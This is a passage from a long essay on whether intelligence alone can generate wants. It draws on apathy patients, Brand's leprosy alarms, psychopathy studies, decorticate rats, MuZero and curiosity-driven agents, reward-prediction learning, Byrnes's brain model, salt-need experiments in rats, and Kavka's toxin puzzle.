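| Words recalled unaided after a delay | 14 ± 1.5 | 5 | 3 |

LD regained much of his drive while his planning and memory stayed poor, so poor planning can't have been the whole reason for his inertia. The professor had a good intellect but no drive. Neither case perfectly separates drive from intelligence, and LD's damage was widespread, but together they suggest that the two depend on partly different circuits.

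### Are the wants gone, or only the power to start?

A patient who lies in the sun might no longer want to be comfortable, or might want to be but be unable to start moving. Some people with brain injuries clearly have the second problem. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. This explanation fits the police officer less well, because he seemed to have lost even his preferences between dishes, and choosing a dish takes hardly any initiative.

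The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment with money. *Disconnecting force from money* compared thirteen patients with the condition to thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, participants were told how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another, they could win more money by squeezing harder, while researchers measured changes in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. The inert patients followed the squeezing instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin responded to the money in much the same way, but they did not squeeze harder when there was more to win.

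So the patients' bodies still responded to what was at stake, and their hands still worked, but the response no longer affected what their hands did. Habib had similarly proposed that part of the basal ganglia turns the emotional value of things into action and spontaneous thought. The comparison group also had a brain disease, one that often causes apathy, so the result does not prove that the patients' emotional responses were normal. Arousal at the sight of money is also not the same as wanting it.

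Whether the patients still want things depends partly on what a want is. If a want is a state that disposes someone to bring something about, then a reaction to money that has no effect on effort hardly counts as one. On the theory that desiring something means that it seems good to you, the patients might have kept more of their desires.

A 70-year-old teacher with the condition told her doctors that her nephew's death was "quite tragic" and would once have devastated her, but was no longer such a big deal. Scientific American reports that such patients recognise sad and happy events for what they are without feeling sad or happy.

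The teacher's remark is a problem for the view that judging something to be bad is enough to make a person care about it. It doesn't refute Korsgaard's claim about reasons, because she listed illness among the things that can stop a reason from moving someone, and she would call these patients irrational in that respect. But the patients can still work out what is true and what would help, so they have lost something else.

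The professor's case is more helpful to the Kantian. He said that he did things only because he ought to, without liking them: "I only eat by principle". Perhaps his sense of what he ought to do moved him without help from any want. A Humean will reply that he still had sixty years of habits, and probably some weak wants. His principles kept a few old routines going, but there is no sign that they led him to start any new project in seven years.

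The case of a patient known as KD suggests that some people without drive lack a response to reward. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes him as a formerly exuberant man of 41 who had strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia. His IQ was in the normal range. He lost his job and lacked the impetus even to claim unemployment benefit. Although he had been a keen music lover, he never set up his music system after moving flat because he "couldn't be bothered".

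The researchers tested him with a game in which a light turned from red to amber to green. He had to move his eyes to a target as soon as possible after green, and the prize shrank the longer he took. Since people need about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, winning a large prize meant guessing when green would come and risking a 10p fine for moving too soon. Healthy volunteers made early movements on 42 per cent of trials, and KD on 8 per cent. In a simpler game that paid only for looking to one side, volunteers took 206 milliseconds to look towards the paying side and 219 towards the other, whereas KD took about 235 milliseconds either way.

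An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, KD took 211 milliseconds to respond towards the paying side and 238 towards the other. The difference disappeared when he came off the drug and returned when he took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he talked more freely, took more interest in events around him and found a job. His score on an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is normal.

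KD had always known about the change in himself, and it had not bothered him much. The drug gave him no new argument for looking for work. This is only one patient, and he and his doctors knew what he was taking, so some of the improvement in his daily life may have had other causes. Riveros and colleagues report that levodopa had no effect on LD. Still, KD's eye movements changed as he went on and off the drug, which is hard to explain by encouragement or practice.

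Apathy probably has more than one cause. In 2006, the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois distinguished between patients who fail to link emotion to action, patients who cannot plan, and patients who do not act on their own initiative at all. The last group has the most severe apathy.

These patients all still have some innate drives. They can feel hunger and pain, but these feelings no longer influence their behavior much. They also hardly think unless prompted, so we can't learn from their cases where long, unprompted reasoning would lead a mind without wants. The cases suggest that such reasoning may never start. This fits Byrnes's view that a thought stays in mind only if some part of the brain rates it as worth having.

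### A warning that does not hurt

People who cannot feel pain lack one drive while the rest of their motivation works normally. The surgeon Paul Brand spent much of his career treating leprosy, which destroys nerves in the hands and feet. He concluded that his patients were losing fingers and toes largely because they did not notice burns, cuts and pressure. *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants*, his 1993 book with Philip Yancey, describes his attempt to build them a substitute for pain.

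Brand's team put pressure sensors into gloves and socks and connected them to a sound in the patient's ear or to flashing lights. The signals partly worked, but the patients did not act on them. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm, decide that it was probably false, and carry on until the screw was in. Brand came to think that a warning had to be unpleasant to be useful, so the team replaced the sound with an electric shock to the armpit, where the patients still had feeling. The patients disliked the shocks, but when they wanted to do something that would trigger one, they switched the device off first and turned it back on afterwards.

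The alarm warned the patients that they were about to injure themselves, and they did not want to lose their fingers. On Hume's account, this should have given them some motive to stop. Perhaps it did, but the motive was too weak to compete with their wish to finish the job. Some patients also doubted the alarm, so their behavior is not a good test of whether belief can motivate action. Brand had more success teaching patients to inspect their hands for wounds and work out what had caused each one, so reasoning from a general desire to stay whole had some use.

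The shocks gave the patients a new aversion, but the patients used their intelligence to escape the shocks instead of the injuries. They could turn the shocks off while they finished tightening a screw, which nobody can do with ordinary pain.

### Knowing the rules without caring

Some people with psychopathy seem to lack concern for others, much as Brand's patients lacked pain. They are a real case somewhat like Pigden's imaginary Martian mantis.

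Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and found much the same pattern of judgments in all three groups. They called their 2010 paper *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. If they are right, understanding a moral rule does not by itself make someone want to follow it.

Some evidence counts against the "know" part. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopathic inmates failed to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as not talking in class. They treated breaking either as equally serious. Blair suspected they were trying to look good. When Eyal Aharoni and colleagues repeated the test in 2012, they told inmates in advance how many of the acts other people considered morally wrong, so that condemning everything would not help.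 Overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well inmates told the two kinds of rule apart.

A better objection, from the philosopher Heidi Maibom, is that people with psychopathy are often bad at looking after their own interests too. They act rashly and don't learn well from punishment. A follower of Kant can therefore say that morality does not move them because their practical reasoning is faulty. That may be true of many offenders in these studies, but it is less plausible for someone who plans carefully for years to enrich himself at other people's expense. Byrnes reports having known people rather like this, who could answer questions about honour and justice correctly but were not motivated by the answers.

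Such people show that a clever person can live for decades among people who care about each other, and understand what caring involves, without coming to care themselves. But because such people have plenty of wants, they don't show what a mind with none would do.

### Wanting without a cortex

Animals that lose most of their intelligence can keep many of their wants, which we would not expect if intelligence produced those wants. *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex*, a 2007 review by the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, describes rats whose whole cortex was removed soon after birth, leaving the brainstem, the hypothalamus and much of the basal ganglia. The rats grow up to eat, groom, swim and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate, and females can raise pups to maturity, though less competently than other rats. A casual observer might not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage.

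Young rats without a cortex also play. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found in 1994 that they still invited each other to wrestle, although they pinned each other down less often than intact rats did. These animals do badly at tasks that require putting many steps in order or using a paw skilfully. They generally do not hoard food or build proper nests.

These rats are nearly the opposite of Habib's professor, who had a working cortex and damaged basal ganglia. He could reason well when asked but pursued almost nothing, while they pursue food and company with little ability to plan. A mammal's basic wants therefore do not seem to need much reasoning. But this does not show that the cortex adds nothing to wanting. Rats without one can still learn simple things, so they have some intelligence left, and nobody knows what a rat would have to do to show that it had a considered preference.

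### A game player with nothing to win

An experimenter can completely remove a computer program's drive without changing anything else. Byrnes's example is MuZero, a 2019 Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. Its only goal comes from a reward signal, such as a point for winning. Byrnes says that if the programmers fixed this signal at zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would certainly not start fighting for justice.

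MuZero chooses a move by simulating several sequences of moves and estimating how much reward each will lead to. If reward is always zero, it learns to predict zero for every sequence, and the search gives no reason to prefer one move over another. Its moves then depend on chance and on any biases its network started with, so at most it might fall into an arbitrary habit.

However, this is a weaker test of whether intelligence is enough for wanting than it seems, because MuZero learns about a game only by learning to predict rewards, the value of positions and its own choice of moves. It doesn't try to predict what the screen or board will look like. Without any reward, it would therefore learn next to nothing about chess, and we would be testing an ignorant program without goals rather than a clever one. A fairer test would use a program that also learned to predict what it sees. That program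 could learn a great deal about chess without reward, but if it chose moves only by their expected reward, it would still have no reason to prefer winning to losing.

Programmers also built the program so that only reward could decide its moves. A Kantian could fairly object that this leaves out the capacity to respond to reasons. The example proves something about one way of building a mind, and Byrnes thinks the brain works in roughly the same way.

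### Is curiosity an exception?

Some programs seem to learn well even when they aren't rewarded for winning. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without giving them the score. Many of the agents got better at the games anyway. One found its way through several levels of Super Mario Bros., and two agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep up long rallies. The agents also often avoided dying, although there was no penalty for it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

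Burda's team gave these agents a reward, so the agents did not find goals for themselves. Each agent had a network that tried to predict what would happen next, and the agent received more reward when the prediction was worse. It therefore learned to go wherever it would be surprised. In a maze, the researchers put up a virtual television whose channel the agent could change at random. The television distracted the agent because the unpredictable screen never stopped being surprising, whereas someone exploring in order to understand the maze would have got bored with it.

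*Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) explains why curiosity belongs with hunger among the innate drives. Psychologists became interested in curiosity partly because monkeys would work at puzzles for no prize, and other animals would learn a response just to make a light come on. These experiences are rewarding because of a built-in mechanism, as eating is, and not because the animal has learned to link them with food. Hunger tracks the state of the body and returns when blood sugar falls, while curiosity tracks what the brain has learned and does not return once the animal knows the thing, unless it forgets.

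Baldassarre also distinguishes between the part of a mind that acquires knowledge, the mechanism that measures how much it has acquired, and the part whose behaviour the measurement affects. In Burda's agents, the predicting network acquires the knowledge but has no preference for surprise. The programmers supplied that preference by counting prediction errors as reward. If they had reversed the sign of the reward, the same network would have served an agent that sought out whatever was most predictable, which might have meant staying in front of a wall.

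Curiosity may still be special, because a mind that has to find its own experience might never become intelligent without it. Byrnes thinks such a drive is probably necessary early on, when a learner knows too little to see what knowledge is good for. Later, the learner could seek information because information had proved useful for other things it wanted.

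## How do innate drives grow into wants for things no gene describes?

People are born with hunger and curiosity, but nobody is born wanting a promotion or a first edition. If Hume was right that reasoning alone cannot produce such wants, they must grow out of something a person already has. Psychologists have a fairly good understanding of one way this happens. When a creature finds something good, whatever leads to it comes to seem good too. How much this explains depends partly on how many things a creature finds good from the start.

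### Monkeys, puzzles and cloth mothers

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought a short list of innate drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, could explain motivation. They thought most other wants, including a baby's love for its mother, came from association with these drives. The psychologist Harry Harlow, who worked with monkeys at the University of Wisconsin, found wants that the list did not cover.

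In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported that monkeys kept working at a mechanical puzzle left in their cages, and became good at it, even though they got no food for opening it. To open the puzzle, a monkey had to undo a pin, a hook and a hasp in the right order. The researchers concluded that monkeys have a drive to handle things. But it is hard to rule out that the monkeys kept at it because they had learned earlier in life that prying things open leads to food.

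Newborn monkeys have no such history. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) described taking infant monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and raising them with two artificial ones, a bare wire frame and a block of wood wrapped in soft cloth. Some infants could get milk only from the wire mother, and the others only from the cloth mother. Both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother, which is evidence against the idea that infants come to love whatever feeds them.

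In *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, Harlow and Zimmerman (1959) reported that this preference lasted over 165 days. The infants that fed from the wire mother did not become more responsive to her as they got older, although they had more chances to associate her with milk. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) described frightening the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that marched towards them beating a drum. Most infants ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

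These results count against one detail of Schroeder's account of desire, in which a baby comes to want its mother because she keeps appearing just before its stomach is full. Feeding seems to have mattered very little to Harlow's monkeys. But the account needs only a small change. If soft contact is rewarding from birth, an infant can learn to want whatever supplies it, even a block of wood wrapped in cloth.

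Some people go much further than Schroeder and argue that we learn nearly all our wants from pleasure and pain. They say that a child whose parents celebrate every A on her report card comes to crave the grade itself, and that people everywhere want others to accept them only because rejection leads to trouble everywhere. One argument for this view is that the human genome has about three billion base pairs while the brain has trillions of connections, so genes cannot encode anything as specific as "seek the approval of people in authority".

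The argument shows that genes can't specify every connection in the brain, but to create a drive they only have to build a mechanism that responds to a signal the brain already receives, such as the feel of something soft against the skin. A defender could reply that soft contact is one of the pleasures from which infants learn. That would save the theory, but the theory would then differ from its rivals mainly in how many innate pleasures it allows. The most disputed candidates are social, such as Byrnes's proposed Approval Reward, a drive that would reward people for thoughts and acts they imagine others approving of.

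On the other hand, even an obvious drive like hunger may be less innate than it seems. In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) describe experiments in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while hungry. Thirsty pups likewise had to learn to look for water. Another researcher found that after young rats went without food for the first time, they ate too little to make up for it, though they soon learned to eat more. A rat may therefore be built so that eating is good when its body needs food, but still have to learn to look for food.

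### How a poker chip becomes worth working for

In the 1930s, the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave out grapes. The chimpanzees would then work for chips, for example by lifting a weighted handle. They also learned to prefer chips that bought grapes to chips that bought nothing. No gene could have given them an interest in poker chips, so they must have acquired it because the chips got them grapes.

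A simple rule from the theory of learning describes how this could happen. Let *V* be the learned value of the situation an animal is in, which is its stored estimate of how much good will follow. Let *r* be the reward it gets on leaving that situation, and let *V′* be the learned value of the next situation. After each experience, the animal updates its estimate like this:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

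The part in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between how well things turned out and how well the animal expected them to. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ makes value further in the future count for less.

Suppose a chimpanzee presses a lever to get a token, then exchanges the token for food. Let the learning rate α be 0.5, the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the food be worth 1, and let the lever and the token both start with a value of 0. The first time, the token leads to food, so its value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The lever's value stays at 0 because the token had no value when the chimpanzee received it. The second time, the lever leads to a token worth 0.5, so the lever's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

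| Times round | Value of the token | Value of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Many | close to 1 | close to 0.9 |

Value therefore spreads backwards from the food, one step at a time. If the chimpanzee had to fetch a key before it could press the lever, the key would start to gain value a round later than the lever.

Recordings from neurons that release dopamine fit this rule well in simple cases. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) explain in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* that these neurons respond strongly when an untrained animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the cue and hardly at all to the reward. The prediction error behaves in the same way, because a fully expected reward is no better than the animal's estimate.

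If the food were worth nothing to the chimpanzee, *r* would be 0 at every step. The values of the token and the lever would then stay at 0, even if the chimpanzee learned that levers produce tokens and tokens produce food.

Like the MuZero example, this fits Hume's view without proving that he was right about people. But the rule does show how a mind could come to pursue many new things without reasoning its way to any of them. It doesn't show whether the chimpanzee wants tokens for their own sake, or would keep wanting them after they stopped buying grapes.

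### How a thought gets its value

A chimpanzee has handled its tokens and levers many times. People also want things they have only thought about, such as a holiday in a country they have never visited. A drive can produce a want like that only if it somehow responds to thoughts.

It is hard to see how genes could directly make a person want money. Each person learns her own concept of money and stores it in a pattern of brain activity that depends on her experience. Genes cannot specify that pattern in advance, so they cannot connect it directly to a feeling of reward. They can only build connections to signals that arrive at predictable places, such as sweetness from the tongue or pain from the skin.

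Byrnes proposed a model of how the brain works around this problem. He divides the brain into a *Learning Subsystem*, which learns everything from scratch and includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a *Steering Subsystem*, which is mostly hardwired and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Suppose a woman at her desk thinks of fetching some sweets from a shelf. In Byrnes's model, her cortex produces this thought, which includes both the walk to the shelf and the sweets. A large set of predictors, which he places mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, then scores the thought. Each predictor has learned from experience to anticipate one signal. For example, one estimates how likely she is to taste something sweet soon, and another how likely she is to get goosebumps. A much larger predictor estimates the thought's *valence*, Byrnes's word for how good or bad it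 is overall as a guide to action.

The hardwired circuits combine these scores with information about her body, such as whether she is hungry or in pain, and set the thought's actual valence. They often adopt the predictor's estimate, but they can override it. If the valence is high, the thought stays in her mind and she gets up. If it is low, another thought replaces it, perhaps about finishing her work first. Whatever happens next trains the predictors to score similar thoughts more accurately.

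The hardwired circuits work without any information about shelves or sweets. They receive a fixed set of scores, and a high score for sweetness is always the same signal, whatever thought produced it. Learning connects each person's own concepts to those scores. On Byrnes's account, this is how a drive that evolved long before sweet shops existed can make someone want to go to one.

With enough repetition, value can also move from the sweets to the walk itself, as it moved from the food to the token. The walk can then continue as a habit, without any thought of its consequences. Byrnes says he might find himself walking to the shelf without thinking of the sweets at all.

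In this model, reasoning can greatly change what people want. It can produce a thought that nobody has had before, or reveal that a plan will lead somewhere unexpected, and the new thought may get a very different score from the old one. But the score always depends on the hardwired circuits and on what the predictors have learned from them, so reasoning cannot create a want from nothing.

All this is one researcher's hypothesis, and neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain makes decisions. Parts of the hypothesis have independent support. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from place-tracking neurons in rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. The neurons' activity represented positions ahead of the rat, first along one path and then along the other, as though the rats were imagining each in turn. That fits the idea that animals evaluate possible actions one after another,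 but it doesn't show that a set of separate predictors sends signals to hardwired circuits. Byrnes bases that claim partly on an experiment in which rats suddenly wanted something they had learned to avoid.

### The lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound. Each time it appeared, a tube then squirted a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found the taste disgusting and soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and the rats ran up to it and nibbled it. A third lever predicted nothing.

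After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that caused a severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed at it. They pressed it over ten times as much as they had on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

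Later that day, the researchers gave the rats the salt solution again, and the rats licked their lips and paws as they do for sugar. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats were less attracted to the lever and had partly gone back to avoiding it.

The update rule for learned value cannot explain the rats' behavior. After repeated squirts of salt, the lever's learned value must have been well below zero. The rule changes a value only after the animal experiences the outcome, so the rats should have kept away from the lever until a few pleasant tastes had raised its value. Instead, they approached it before they had tasted salt in their new state.

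Robinson and Berridge think that the rats remembered what the lever predicted separately from how bad the salt had tasted. When the lever appeared, the rats recalled the taste of salt, and the state of their bodies then determined how attractive that taste was. This would be useful because an animal that had to discover the value of salt by trial and error might die first. Wild elephants in Kenya that have eaten salty rock from a volcanic cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the cave.

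Byrnes explains the result in much the same way in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The rats' predictors gave the same output as before, a signal that salt was about to arrive. But the hardwired circuits now responded to that signal differently, because they make salt attractive to an animal that is short of it.

Whichever version is right, the rats came to want a metal lever that no gene describes and that had never brought them anything they liked. They had to learn only that the lever meant salt, because the sense that salt is good when the body lacks it was already built in.

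The experiment used only twelve rats, although related experiments had found similar effects with flavours and places that rats associated with salt. The sugar training may also have made the rats more easily attracted to levers, but that would not explain why the lever that predicted nothing stayed unattractive. Byrnes suggests that the rats might have run slightly short of salt while growing up, and learned from their food that salty tastes were good at such times. He thinks this is less likely, but worth checking.

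Salt may also be unusual. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that tasting salt made rats' dopamine neurons less active than usual when the rats were in their normal state, and very active when they were short of salt. The researchers knew of no other food that can be either punishing or rewarding depending on what the body needs, so other drives may produce less dramatic changes.

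### An equation for sudden wanting

Berridge and others call the pull that a cue exerts on behaviour *incentive salience*. In his review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) calls it 'wanting', in quotation marks, to distinguish it from considered desire. This pull usually makes people pursue more urgently what they already want, but it can also draw them towards something they neither desire on reflection nor enjoy.

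Before the lever experiment, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) had already tried to put this idea into mathematical form in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Their model starts with the reward *r* that an animal has learned to associate with a cue, and the discounted value γ*V′* of whatever comes afterwards. It then introduces a number κ (kappa) for the state of the animal's body compared with its state during learning. κ is 1 if nothing has changed, greater than 1 if the animal's need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if the need has shrunk.

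They offer two ways of combining κ with what the animal has learned. In most cases, κ multiplies the reward, so that the cue's pull is

Ṽ = κr + γV′.

If a cue for sugar has a learned reward of 1 and nothing of value comes afterwards, then an animal with a κ of 5 will feel a pull of 5 towards it. This makes sense for an animal that has become much hungrier. But it gives the wrong answer for salt. If the salt lever has a learned reward of −1, multiplying by 5 gives −5, and a rat that badly needed salt would avoid the lever even more than before. For cases like this, the model adds the logarithm of κ:

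Ṽ = r + log κ + γV′.

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the pull is now −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, and the lever attracts the rat. When the rat's salt level returns to normal, κ goes back to 1 and its logarithm to 0, so the lever is as repulsive as it was at the start.

Adding the same amount to every value in a group, or subtracting it, can turn bad things good or good things bad while keeping them in order. Multiplying by a negative number would also turn bad things good, but it would reverse their order. For example, if an illness put someone off a whole range of foods, multiplication would make their favorite food the most disgusting. In reality, that food often remains the least bad.

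Each appetite has its own κ, which is why a shortage of salt made the salt lever more attractive but not the sugar lever. Zhang and colleagues support this with recordings from the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. In rats with normal salt levels, neurons there fired strongly at a tone that predicted sugar, but not at one that predicted intense salt. When the rats were short of salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state. Because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, the recordings can't be used to tell whether the salt tone had gone from bad to good or just from neutral to good.

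The equation describes the sudden change better than it explains it. Someone using the model has to choose a high κ for salt cues when the body lacks salt. The innate drive helps explain how the brain makes the same adjustment, which the equation does not cover.

van Swieten and Bogacz also object that Zhang and colleagues need different formulas for different cases and don't describe how learning happens. They propose a single formula instead. An animal's motivation, *m*, is the level of something its body should have minus the level it does have. The value of gaining an amount *r* is then approximately *m* × *r*. An animal that is 2 units short of salt gets a value of 1 from gaining half a unit. If it has 2 units too much, the same half unit has a value of −1. The change from good to bad follows directly from what the body needs.

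They also cite recordings by Cone and colleagues that do not fit the additive formula. When rats had learned a salt cue with normal salt levels, their dopamine neurons responded little to the cue even after the rats ran short of salt. Under the additive formula, the cue should have become much more valuable. The weak response is also hard to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's findings that their rats rushed to the lever and that the brain region containing these dopamine neurons became more active. Differences between the procedures may explain the conflict, or a cue may be able to attract a rat without much of a dopamine response.

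### Thirsty rats that passed over sugar water

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that an animal's wants often do not adjust automatically to what its body needs, although the salt experiment seems to show that they do.

Researchers trained hungry rats in a cage where pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected so that the rats could not learn anything new during the test. The rats did not press the lever more than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not.

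Before training began, other rats sometimes found sugar water and pellets in their cage, without a lever or chain. Rats that had this experience while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain when they were thirsty again. Rats that had it while hungry showed no such preference. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, because the rats had to learn from experience how good sugar water is when they are thirsty.

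Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats trained to press a lever for food when hungry pressed it just as much when they were less hungry, unless they had previously eaten those pellets while not hungry. According to Burton and Balleine, rats also need direct experience of this kind before their actions reflect changes in how much they want warmth or sex.

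The same thing can happen with disgust. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment in which Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill after they drank sugar water. The illness gave the rats an aversion to the sugar water, but they kept pressing a lever to get it. They pressed less only if they had come into contact with it again after being ill and so discovered that they now disliked it.

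Byrnes says his children have trouble with this kind of learning. When they miss a meal, they get grumpy instead of hungry, and are then astonished at the first bite by how much they wanted to eat.

The thirsty rats had learned to press a lever for sugar water, which would have satisfied their thirst. But their thirst could not direct them towards the lever until they had learned from experience that sugar water would satisfy it.

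In one exception, other researchers repeated the experiment with weaker sugar water, and the rats preferred the right lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that very dilute sugar water tastes much like ordinary water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, these rats also relied on experience, but they had gained it before the experiment started.

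### Why salt and sugar water gave different results

The rats in the salt experiment behaved as though they knew salt would be good for them, while the thirsty rats behaved as though they had no idea sugar water would be. One difference is that the rats only had to see the salt lever, which served as a cue, whereas the thirsty rats had to press the sugar-water lever to get a result. Robinson and Berridge consider this important because they think bodily need can directly change how attractive a cue is, but does not directly change decisions an animal makes by remembering how good an action's results were.

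Burton and Balleine similarly argue that an animal's idea of what its action will produce is connected to its drives only indirectly, through the emotional response the animal has when it eats or drinks the result. Until the animal has had that response to a drink while thirsty, its thirst will not affect how much it works for that drink.

Byrnes thinks timing matters more than whether the animal has to act. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived just as the lever went back in. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to where the drink appeared and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that specific bodily predictions, such as that a drink is about to arrive, fade quickly with delay or distraction, while predictions of overall valence can reach much further into the future.

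He gives the example of someone whose crush has agreed to go out with them once they get a proper job. Two months later, the person is checking the spelling in a covering letter. The thought of the romance motivates them a little to press the spellcheck button, but pressing it does not make their heart race. If the crush walked into the room and asked them out, their heart would race straight away.

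On this view, a thirsty rat that thinks of pressing the lever does not strongly predict that it is about to drink, so its hardwired thirst circuits have nothing to respond to. Its valence predictor does respond to the thought of the lever, but it learned the value of sugar water when the rat was hungry. Drinking sugar water while thirsty lets the predictor learn its value in that state.

The best evidence for Byrnes's explanation comes from something Balleine noticed in an early experiment on hunger. To get food, the rats had to press a lever and then open a flap. Rats that had learned to do this when very hungry went on pressing the lever when they were full, but mostly did not open the flap. Rats that had learned when full and were then tested when hungry pressed the lever slowly but opened the flap often. Both were actions to get food, so the difference between cues and actions does not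 easily explain this. But the flap was closer to the food. It may also have smelled of food, which would have made it partly a cue, but a later and more careful experiment also found that rats needed less experience when the food was closer.

An experiment that Dickinson and D. J. Nicholas published in 1983 looks at first like evidence against Byrnes. Rats that had learned about salt water in a cage with a lever pressed the lever more when they were short of salt, even though they had never tasted salt in that state and had to walk to the drink. In one version, the lever had given some rats salt water and others plain water, and each group had received the other drink without doing anything. Both groups pressed the lever equally often. If they had been pressing it to get salt, the rats that had earned salt with it should have pressed it more. Byrnes suggests that just being in the cage made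 the rats expect salt, which excited them into doing whatever came to mind, including pressing the lever.

The experiments have not settled which explanation is right, and more than one may be partly correct. Byrnes acknowledges that the difference between salt and sugar could also matter, though he thinks other experiments with salt count against this. In all the explanations, however, a drive affects behaviour only through certain connections, some of which must come from experience.

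Dickinson once noticed the same gap in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons on the stalls, and when he put a piece in his mouth, he gagged. He had acquired an aversion to watermelon overnight, but it did not affect his plans until he got near the fruit.

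In January 2026, Byrnes added that this example had led him to draw the line too sharply, at least for humans. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt sick just thinking about watermelon. Some bodily predictions can therefore respond to distant or imagined events once a person has had the right experience, so people may be able to feel a drive's response to something far away just by thinking about it.

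## Can something wanted as a means come to be wanted for its own sake?

John Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for poker chips because they could exchange them for grapes. People seem to keep wanting some things even after those things stop serving their original purpose. A man who took up the piano to impress his neighbours may still play every evening after they have moved away. If wants like his really no longer depend on that purpose, people can acquire final wants they weren't born with, and reasoning may have helped to produce some of them.

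### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that you can acquire a new want simply by deciding to have it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

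By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You know this in advance, so you expect not to drink it, which means you don't really intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight fails for the same reason. The contract also rules out tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist or promising all your money to a political party you hate if you don't drink.

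Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. The million dollars gives you a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen thought that a rational person could win the money by resolving to drink the toxin and then drinking it. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both of them.

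Kavka's puzzle is about intentions, and wants are a little different, since nobody needs a reason to be thirsty. But wanting something for its own sake seems at least as hard to bring about for a prize. Suppose the billionaire offered the money to anyone who, at midnight tonight, loved the taste of olives. A woman who hates olives would have an excellent reason to love them but would still hate them. Given a year, she might well succeed by eating an olive a day. Kavka had to rule out hypnotists because indirect methods can work, and in ordinary life people are free to use them.

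### Choosing a career before caring about it

*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) describes one indirect method that many people use. Kate, a teenager, wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to value surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

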